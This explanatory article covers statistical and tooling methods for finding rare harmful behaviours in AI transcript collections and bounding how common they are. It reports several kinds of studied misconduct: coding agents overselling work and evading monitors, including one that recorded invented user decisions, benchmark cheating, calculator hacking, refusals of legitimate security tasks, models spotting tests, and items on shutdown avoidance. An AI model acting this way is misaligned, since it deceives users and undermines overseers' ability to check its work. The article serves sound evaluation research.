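Running a strong judge on every transcript is expensive, so researchers often filter the collection with a cheap model first. Suppose our 100,000 transcripts average 1,000 tokens each, the filter costs $0.10 per million tokens and the judge costs $5. If the filter passes 90% of the harmful transcripts and 5% of the harmless ones, the judge receives 18 of the 20 harmful transcripts and 4,999 harmless ones. If the judge then flags 90% of the harmful transcripts it receives and 0.5% of the harmless ones, it will flag about 16 harmful transcripts and 25 harmless ones.

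The two stages cost about $35, compared with $500 for running the judge on everything. A person could read the 41 flagged transcripts in about two hours, at three minutes each.

In general, if the two stages have recalls *r*₁ and *r*₂ and false positive rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, and their errors are independent, then

recall = *r*₁*r*₂

precision = *p* *r*₁*r*₂ / (*p* *r*₁*r*₂ + (1 − *p*)*f*₁*f*₂).

In this example, recall is 81% and precision is 39%. The table shows the results for stricter and more lenient filters with the same judge.

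| Filter | Sent to the judge | Total cost | Cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (passes 60% of cases, 1% of the rest) | 1,012 | $15 | 10.8 | 5 |
| Medium (90%, 5%) | 5,017 | $35 | 16.2 | 25 |
| Lenient (98%, 20%) | 20,016 | $110 | 17.6 | 100 |
| No filter | 100,000 | $500 | 18 | 500 |

The lenient filter finds 1.4 more cases on average than the medium one, but it costs $75 more and adds almost four hours of reading. That seems worthwhile when a single case could put someone in hospital. The strict filter costs only $20 less than the medium one, and it removes eight of the 20 cases before the judge can read them, while the medium filter removes two.

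Real filters and judges often make the same mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same harmless questions about side effects, nearly all of the judge's 500 false alarms could pass the filter, and precision would fall to about 3%. Shared misses are less of a problem, because if the judge misses only cases the filter has already missed, overall recall is 90% instead of 81%.

### Docent and Inspect Scout

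Two widely available tools search large collections of transcripts for behaviors that a user describes. One is Docent, which the AI research organization Transluce built to analyze agent transcripts. These can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. The user's description becomes a rubric, a detailed procedure for deciding whether the behavior is present. Writing a rubric can be difficult because people disagree about what counts as sycophancy, for example, as a Transluce speaker points out in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*.

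In the current design, described in Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a structured query first selects transcripts by attributes such as task or model. A language model then applies the rubric to each transcript in a separate call, and another call groups the results. For example, a researcher could ask whether agents tried to open files that don't exist, then group those failures by cause. *A framework for verifiable analysis of AI behavior* describes a demonstration in which Transluce used Docent to find cheating on SWE-rebench, a software engineering benchmark, in about 15 minutes.

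Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applies rubrics for overselling and monitor evasion to 8,600 real coding sessions. Overselling means that an agent makes its work sound more complete or better checked than it is, and monitor evasion means that it weakens review or monitoring without permission. In sessions from the public SWE-chat collection, the judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 and severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% for monitor evasion and 0.1% for overselling.

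One severe case shows why the judge has to read the whole session. A tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. For each question, the agent recorded a specific choice as the user's decision. No keyword would identify this as misconduct, because the record looks normal unless compared with the empty answers.

According to *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Transluce refined the rubrics by testing them on 100 random sessions, comparing the results with a small set of human labels, and having a second model argue against every severe flag. These checks mainly targeted false positives. At a prevalence of 2%, 100 random sessions would contain about two severe cases, too few to measure recall. At our prevalence, they would contain an average of 0.02 cases, so a researcher would need to write or plant examples to learn what the rubric misses.

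The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built the other tool, Inspect Scout, with Meridian Labs. It runs scanners, functions that search a transcript using either fixed patterns or a language model. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists scanners for refusals, for signs that a model recognizes it is being evaluated, and for attempts to use unavailable tools. AISI advises checking a subset of a scanner's results against human labels and having several people label anything subjective.

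Dubois and colleagues used Inspect Scout to investigate unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security challenges. They read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found agents that declined key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or stopped halfway. A keyword scanner for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few cases. But models refused in many different ways, especially across model generations, and some clear refusals contained none of the obvious words. They concluded that refusals were probably lowering the scores and that measuring the effect required a more sophisticated scanner.

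### Classify first, then cluster the hits

Searching before clustering makes rare cases less likely to be hidden. Our judge flagged 41 transcripts, 16 of them harmful. If we cluster only those 41, the harmful ones are mixed with 25 others instead of almost 100,000. By the earlier *k*-means formula, they need to be about 1.3σ from the rest to get their own center, while the 20 harmful transcripts in the full collection need to be 56σ away. A model can also summarize only the flagged advice, so that the embeddings no longer depend mainly on whether the user asked about meals or marathons.

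Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring prevalence, and open-ended clusters for understanding what each category contains. It warns that two runs of Insights on the same data will produce different clusters, so differences in cluster size may be due to chance.

*Who's in Charge?* is a full example of this approach, with four steps:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened 1,499,397 conversations, removing those with little relevance to disempowerment, such as purely technical ones. It also removed those in which users showed malicious intent. This left 110,233, or 7.35%.
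2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of disempowerment potential and four factors that might worsen it, such as emotional attachment to the AI.
3. For each severity level, Opus summarized the relevant behavior.
4. The pipeline embedded these summaries, clustered them with *k*-means and labeled the clusters.

The most common severe form, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential of this kind formed 132 clusters, averaging about 55 conversations each. Clustering all 1.5 million conversations at that average size would have produced about 27,000 clusters. In one of the severe clusters, the AI told users that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and it treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof.

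The same approach found a behavior about as rare as the one in our running example. About 1 in 5,500 conversations (0.018%) showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. One cluster covered about 50 instances of people sending messages the AI had drafted or coached, and many of these people regretted it.

Clustering the hits can also expose classifier mistakes that the overall count would not reveal. The category for treating the AI as an authority contained 539 conversations in eight clusters, but in the second most common relationship, the roles were reversed, and users made the AI call them "Master" or act as a servant.

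The screening step lost some cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations from user feedback, Haiku removed 11.7% of the conversations that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe for disempowerment potential. This figure excludes cases that the classifiers also missed. The loss may have been different in the main study, where Haiku removed 93% of all conversations, compared with 78% in the test.

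A human labeler's ratings matched Opus's exactly in 74% of 350 comparisons and were within one level in 96%. However, the comparisons came from only 50 conversations, and even a small error rate matters for rare behaviors. About 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the screen, were rated as having severe potential for reality distortion. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of ordinary conversations as severe, it would produce almost that many severe ratings by mistake. A test on 50 ordinary conversations would have a 60% chance of showing no such error. *Who's in Charge?* cautions against treating its rates as precise.

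Fixed categories therefore don't guarantee an accurate estimate of prevalence. If a judge with recall *r* and false positive rate *f* flags a share *q* of the collection, the estimated prevalence is

*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*).

Without a filter, our judge would flag 0.518% of transcripts, 26 times the true prevalence. With *r* at 90% and *f* at exactly 0.5%, the formula corrects this to 0.02%. But if we had estimated *f* at 0.4% from a small test, the formula would give 0.13%, more than six times too high. For very rare behaviors, it is safer to have people check every hit, then correct the count for the judge's recall.

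### What if nobody thought to describe it?

The main objection to targeted search is that it finds only what someone thought to describe. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution accidentally included in a configuration file. Searching for that exact text could find every use of the solution, but nobody would run that search before learning of the leak. Dubois and colleagues mention a similar problem in AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent behavior. Error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which could reveal to a model that it was in a test, but researchers discovered this only later.

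Asking a judge to look for anything suspicious may not solve the problem. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which iQuest used git log to retrieve the official fix for a bug. The judge considered it "a routine investigation step", but flagged it after the researchers described the known exploit. This example involved only one action and one judge, so it doesn't show how often judges miss unfamiliar misconduct. But a judge may well overlook the same exploits as its user, since an exploit that few people have written about is also less likely to be in its training data.

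Zhong and colleagues also tested whether examples found with Hodoscope would help judges detect cheating on ImpossibleBench. The basic prompt already included instructions to look for cheating and never to accept changes to the tests. The expanded prompt added six examples, which the researchers had picked in under ten minutes. The table gives averages over runs by three models. Recall is measured at the threshold where the judge wrongly flags 5% of honest runs.

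| Judge | AUROC, basic prompt | AUROC, with examples | Recall, basic prompt | Recall, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples helped GPT-4.1 on both measures. GPT-4o-mini ranked the runs better but still caught no cheating at that threshold. GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest judge, lost almost a third of its recall. If the same change happened with our collection, the judge would find about 12 of the 20 cases instead of 17, with about 5,000 false alarms either way.

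Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have anchored the stronger judge on particular kinds of cheating, even though the prompt said the list was incomplete. They didn't test other examples or a different number of examples, so a better selection might have worked. A researcher who wants to add examples should compare both prompts on transcripts with known answers. The researcher could also run both prompts on the collection and read everything that either one flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

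A broader description can catch behaviors nobody anticipated. Dubois and colleagues suggest starting with a general query, such as "any error", and narrowing it later, or including an "other" category with an explanation for each use. "Advice that could harm the user" would cover our 20 transcripts even if nobody had thought about medicines. But if the judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless transcripts, there would be 2,000 false alarms, which would take a person about 100 hours to read.

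### From discovery to search and back

Open-ended discovery can supply the descriptions that search needs, and search can then count the cases. A researcher can repeat the following steps:

1. Read random transcripts, outliers and differences between groups, and note anything worrying.
2. Write a description of each worrying behavior, with borderline cases and examples of what doesn't count.
3. Apply it to a sample, read the hits, and correct the description.
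4. Apply the final version to outputs that played no part in writing it, and count the confirmed cases.
5. Cluster the hits, and write new descriptions for any distinct behaviors among them.

Several of the studies above used parts of this loop. *Who's in Charge?* used a model to summarize feedback conversations in general terms related to empowerment, then clustered the summaries to help develop its categories. Transluce chose overselling and monitor evasion after reading individual sessions, and Dubois and colleagues built their refusal scanner after reading failed runs.

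The loop makes discovery much easier, because the researcher needs to find only one of the 20 harmful transcripts to begin. With a description based on that one, the medium filter and the judge would find about 16 of the 20 for $35. However, a description based on one case can be too narrow. If the researcher found the meal plan first and described the behavior as "claiming that a diet replaces a blood-pressure tablet", the search would miss the user who was told to stop insulin before a marathon. Reading near-misses as well as hits can show where to widen the description. After each change, the researcher has to search the whole collection again so that the counts are comparable.

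## What can be concluded when nothing is found?

Suppose a researcher searches all 100,000 transcripts for advice to stop a prescribed medicine, checks every hit and finds no real cases. The assistant may never give such advice, it may give it too rarely to appear in this collection, or the search may have missed some cases. The empty result doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does limit how common the behavior is likely to be.

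### The rule of three

If a behavior has prevalence *p*, then *n* independent outputs contain no cases with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, as in the earlier calculation for reading at random. The usual upper bound is the prevalence at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

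*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, a researcher who reads 500 random transcripts and finds nothing gets an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6%, on the behavior's rate. The bad advice in our example is 30 times rarer than that, so the empty result is no reason to think it doesn't occur. Lowering the bound to 1 in 5,000 takes 15,000 transcripts.

The bound means that if the behavior were more common than 3/*n*, at least 95% of samples this size would have contained a case. This is different from a 95% probability that the prevalence is below 3/*n*.

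How strongly finding nothing favors a lower rate over a higher one depends on which rates are compared. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, divides the probability of finding nothing at the higher rate by the probability at the lower rate. For a test of 520 prompts, comparing 1 in 1,000 with 1 in 2,000 gives a ratio of 0.77, so finding nothing barely favors the lower rate. Comparing 1% with 0.5% gives 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. Kaur concludes that tests of this size are adequate for common failures and far too small for rare ones.

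### Allowing for missed cases

The rule of three assumes that the search recognizes every case. If its recall is *s*, an output yields a confirmed case with probability *ps*, and the bound becomes

*p* ≈ 3/(*ns*).

If a search of 100,000 outputs at 60% recall finds nothing, it gives the same upper bound on the behavior's rate as a perfect search of 60,000 outputs, which is 1 in 20,000. Ten million outputs could contain 500 cases and still be consistent with this result.

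| Recall | Upper bound after finding nothing in 100,000 | Cases this allows in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 33,000 | 300 |
| 60% | 1 in 20,000 | 500 |
| 20% | 1 in 6,700 | 1,500 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,700 | 6,000 |

Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining trial results, advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly each trial looked for side effects, how many patients it followed, and for how long.

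These bounds describe the traffic that the 100,000 transcripts came from. The researcher can conclude more about the collection itself. If it contains *k* cases, a search with recall *s* misses them all with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*. With 60% recall and four cases, this probability is 2.6%, so the collection probably has fewer than four. But this assumes that the search misses each case independently. If the judge model accepts any advice that sounds polite and confident, and all 20 cases sound that way, it will miss all of them.

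A reported rate of 0% may be a rounded figure rather than a count of zero. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Kaur, 2026), which audits the results that AI developers report, points out that 0% doesn't establish a count of zero unless the developer also gives the number of trials and the rounding rule. For example, 49 cases in 10,000 outputs is a rate of 0.49%, which rounds to 0%. In nine public disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both the cases and the trials.

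### Measuring recall with planted cases

A researcher can estimate a search's recall by writing transcripts that show the behavior, mixing them into the collection, running the whole search and counting how many of them it finds. If it finds 12 of 20, the estimated recall is 60%.

With only 20 plants, this estimate is rough. A search with a true recall of 39% would find 12 or more of them about 5% of the time. A cautious researcher would use 39% in the formula, which raises the upper bound from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 13,000. If the search found 120 of 200 plants, the cautious figure would be about 54% and the bound 1 in 18,000. Because the bound on recall and the bound from the search each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the final bound holds with at least 90% confidence, not 95%.

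Researchers have to add planted transcripts at the start of the pipeline, because adding finished summaries at the clustering step doesn't test how often the summarizing model omits the behavior. Planting too many transcripts at once also distorts the test. By the earlier *k*-means formula, 20 similar transcripts beside a cluster of 1,000 must lie about 5.7σ away to get their own center, but 200 need only about 2σ, so the plants could form a cluster when the real cases would not. Running the pipeline on ten copies of the collection, with 20 plants in each, would avoid this.

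Planted examples that are too easy to find cause the most serious error. Suppose each one is a short conversation in which the assistant writes "stop taking your tablets", and the search finds 90% of them. The real cases are single remarks in long conversations about meals and travel, and the search finds only 10% of those. The researcher would report an upper bound of 1 in 30,000 when the correct bound is 1 in 3,300. Even with all 20 real cases in the collection, the search would find none of them 12% of the time.

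Basing the planted cases on ones the same search found earlier doesn't help, because the search is already good at finding those. It is better to base them on cases from user complaints or random reading. Kaur recommends a similar check for tests that try to provoke harmful behavior, which is to run them on a model known to be capable of it. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often the tests succeed on them. Even this check can overstate recall if the model under test recognizes the test and behaves better than usual.

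### When cases arrive in bursts

The rule of three also requires independent outputs. A random sample of single outputs, drawn from all the traffic of interest, meets this requirement well enough even if the cases are bunched together. But researchers often sample whole days, whole accounts or several responses to each prompt, and those outputs may not be independent.

Suppose a fault affects the assistant on one day in 20 and makes it give the bad advice in 1 in 100 conversations on those days. The overall prevalence is 1 in 2,000. A researcher who takes 100,000 transcripts from a single day has a 95% chance of picking a day without the fault. They would find nothing and report an upper bound of 1 in 20,000, although the behavior is ten times as common.

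A standard correction divides the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of outputs in each group and ρ measures how alike the outputs in a group are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (all the same). If our 100,000 transcripts came from 2,000 users with 50 each, and ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 5.9. The transcripts would be equivalent to about 17,000 independent ones, and at 60% recall the bound would rise to about 1 in 3,400. Kaur warns that putting the corrected sample size into a formula for independent trials is only a rough approximation, and recommends modeling the dependence directly.

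Reports of test results often leave out the information needed for such a correction. In Kaur's example, the developer of Claude 2 tested 328 prompts with five responses each and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful response. The 95% confidence interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters too, but readers can't calculate it because the developer didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

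### Replaying real conversations with a new model

An empty result also applies only to the kind of outputs that the researcher sampled. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On one similarity measure, prompts within a test set scored 0.18 with one another but only 0.057 with the real queries. Finding no harm with the test prompts therefore says little about ordinary use, unless there is a reason to expect the same behavior in both. (Test prompts may still resemble deliberate attacks, which the comparison didn't cover.)

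OpenAI developed a method called Deployment Simulation to get closer to real use before a model's release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
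4. Write a grading prompt for each known kind, and use the share of replies it flags as a forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It left out business accounts, users who don't allow OpenAI to train on their data, temporary chats, and conversations with attached files, so the sample doesn't cover all ChatGPT use.

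OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Three of the four models contributed about 200,000 conversations each. If a behavior occurs at a rate of 1 in 200,000, a sample of 200,000 contains one case on average and none 37% of the time. OpenAI also gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million would have about a 10% chance of containing it.

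Models seldom recognize the simulation as a test, which gives it an advantage over conventional tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those in every set of conventional tests. When nothing is found, it is therefore less likely that the model behaved well because it noticed the test.

### What the audit for new behaviors can rule out

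The search in step 3 found one new behavior, calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the audit would have exposed the behavior before release.

Williams and colleagues describe the audit as an automated pipeline but say little about how it picks out suspicious replies. According to an appendix, a separate review then checks whether each proposed behavior fits any of the 20 categories they already track. If it doesn't, they write a grading prompt for it and count how often it occurs in the sample.

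They applied this procedure to about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kinds of misbehavior. From this they derived an upper bound of 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000, on how often any new kind occurs. The rule of three would give about 1 in 233,000. Their bound is higher because they assume that the audit detects a behavior only if it occurs at least ten times, and because they allow for up to ten unknown behaviors, any of which the audit might miss.

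A behavior that occurs in 1 in 35,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. For ten such behaviors, the chance that at least one appears fewer than ten times is at most ten times 0.5%, or 5%.

The calculation also assumes that the audit never misses a behavior that occurs ten times or more. If it overlooked 40% of such behaviors, the chance of missing any particular one would be at least 40%, and a larger sample would help only if it made the behavior easier to notice. Calculator hacking is the only test of this assumption, and an easy one, because it was the most frequent form of misalignment measured in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues call this "limited positive evidence about sensitivity".

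### A forecast that was 21 times too low

Forecasts of how often known behaviors would occur were also furthest off for calculator hacking. The simulation of GPT-5.4 predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would match GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been more accurate.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. When GPT-5.4 continued its own real conversations inside the simulation, the rates of behaviors still didn't match those in the product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product's environment, their largest error for any behavior would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with a different system than the product did, which they have since fixed.

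The error shows how finding no cases in a simulation can mislead. At 1.7 cases per 100,000, a simulation of 100,000 replies has an 18% chance of containing none. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 3 per 100,000, which would be correct for the simulated replies but only about a twelfth of the product's real rate.

Most forecasts were much better. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all models. For types of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But across all 20 behaviors for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

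Rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For the typical behavior, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of it. It is therefore doubtful that outputs from a single short period are independent, as the rule of three requires.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A test too small to show a behavior may still show how close some queries come to producing it. Jones and colleagues use each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled output shows the behavior, to forecast what will happen with many more queries.

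They convert the elicitation probability *p* of each query into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*).

The score rises with *p*. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. If the line continues, the score that only one query in *n* exceeds is

ψ(*n*) = α + β · ln *n*,

where α and β come from the fit. Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest of *n* queries.

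Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability *p* above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. Then −ln *p* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. On a straight line, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | −ln *p* | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.1 | 4.6% |
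| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.0 | 13% |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that becomes a straight line when plotted this way. Jones and colleagues argue for this type only informally, by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training.

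The method was tested on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. To save computation, the tests mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. The method used results from 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the harmful output.

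The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were typically off by a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries and about 20 with 1,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model seem safer than it is.

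In another test, Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, such as acting as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instructions in the small test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

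The extrapolation has several weaknesses. The line is fitted to only ten scores, so a different set of test queries can change it. The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues assume that later queries will resemble the test queries, but attackers adapt and ordinary users find new uses for a model.

The method would fail if the behavior had a sudden trigger. In the earlier example, one query in 5,000 always triggers the behavior and the rest never do, so a test of 1,000 queries would probably miss every trigger. The tested queries would then all have elicitation probabilities of zero, leaving no slope to extrapolate.

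Measuring small probabilities can also be expensive. When the behavior isn't one fixed sentence, the researcher has to sample each query many times.

### Multiplying larger probabilities

RareTrap measures a rare outcome through a series of less rare ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply it to responses that run on for at least 20,000 tokens and to responses that repeat themselves endlessly. If *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on are increasingly severe outcomes, each included in the one before, the probability of the last is

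P(*F*ₘ) = P(*F*₁) · P(*F*₂ | *F*₁) · … · P(*F*ₘ | *F*ₘ₋₁).

For example, a probability of 1 in 5,000 could be the product 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, and each factor is large enough to measure with a modest sample.

The program starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that get the longest responses. It makes small random changes to these and accepts a change only if the new response is still longer than the shortest of those 100 responses. This gives 1,000 prompts with fairly long responses. The program keeps the top 100 again and repeats the process until at least a tenth of the responses pass the target length.

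For the model Qwen3-14B, the first threshold was 440 tokens and the second was 645. Of the next 1,000 prompts, 33.1% produced responses that reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331, or 0.33%. This took 2,800 responses. Compared with using random prompts, the method reduces the number of responses needed by more when the outcome is rarer. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to high reasoning effort, was about 1 in 3,000 and took 3,700 responses. The same number of random prompts would have produced only about one response that long on average.

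In four comparisons with ordinary random sampling, the average RareTrap estimate fell within the 95% range of the direct measurement. Eshra and colleagues don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer outcomes, which random sampling would be too slow to check. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar product of conditional probabilities and targets events as rare as 1 in a billion.

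### Why RareTrap doesn't measure prevalence in use

RareTrap's figures are exact only for the prompts its program generates, which don't come from users. For each prompt, the program draws 200 random numbers and uses the embeddings of a second model, the surrogate, to convert them into 40 tokens, which may not make sense together. The safety filter of Claude's provider blocked 73% of the starting prompts.

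Changing the surrogate changes the prompts, which changes the estimate. The table shows the estimated probability that a response is at least 20,000 tokens long.

| Model tested | Surrogate: the model itself | Surrogate: Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

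Eshra and colleagues describe these figures as controlled reference measures, not estimates of prevalence in deployment. If they were rates in ordinary use, Phi-4-reasoning would answer every question at the length of a short book. The figures are suited to comparisons that use the same prompts, such as between two models, or between one model before and after a repair.

### Which question does each method answer?

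A developer who wants to know whether an assistant ever tells people to stop taking their medicine could use all four methods and get a different kind of answer from each.

| Method | Question | What the researcher must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three with recall | How common could the behavior be in the traffic sampled? | a random sample and a measured recall |
| Deployment Simulation | What would a new model do in recent conversations, and how often? | conversations, plus a grading prompt for each rate |
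| Forecast by Jones and colleagues | How risky is the worst of many more queries likely to be? | the behavior and queries of the right kind |
| RareTrap | What share of a constructed set of prompts leads to an outcome this severe? | a numerical score and a threshold |

The last two methods need someone to specify the behavior first. Jones and colleagues have to be able to recognize it in an output before they can measure an elicitation probability. RareTrap also needs a score that rises gradually as responses get closer to the behavior. Response length is already such a score. For medical advice, a judge model might rate from 0 to 100 how strongly a response discourages treatment. If the judge only answered yes or no, nearly all of the first 1,000 responses would get a "no", and the program couldn't choose the 100 that came closest to the behavior.

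Only an open-ended search, such as the audit in Deployment Simulation, can find a behavior that nobody has thought of. Recall is hardest to establish for such a behavior, because a researcher can't plant examples of something unknown. The researcher can instead plant, for example, 30 kinds of misbehavior without telling the people who run the search what to expect. If the search finds 24 of them, that supports a recall of about 80% for similar kinds at similar frequencies. For a behavior unlike any of the 30, recall could be close to zero, and 3/(*ns*) would then give no useful upper bound, however many outputs the researcher had searched.
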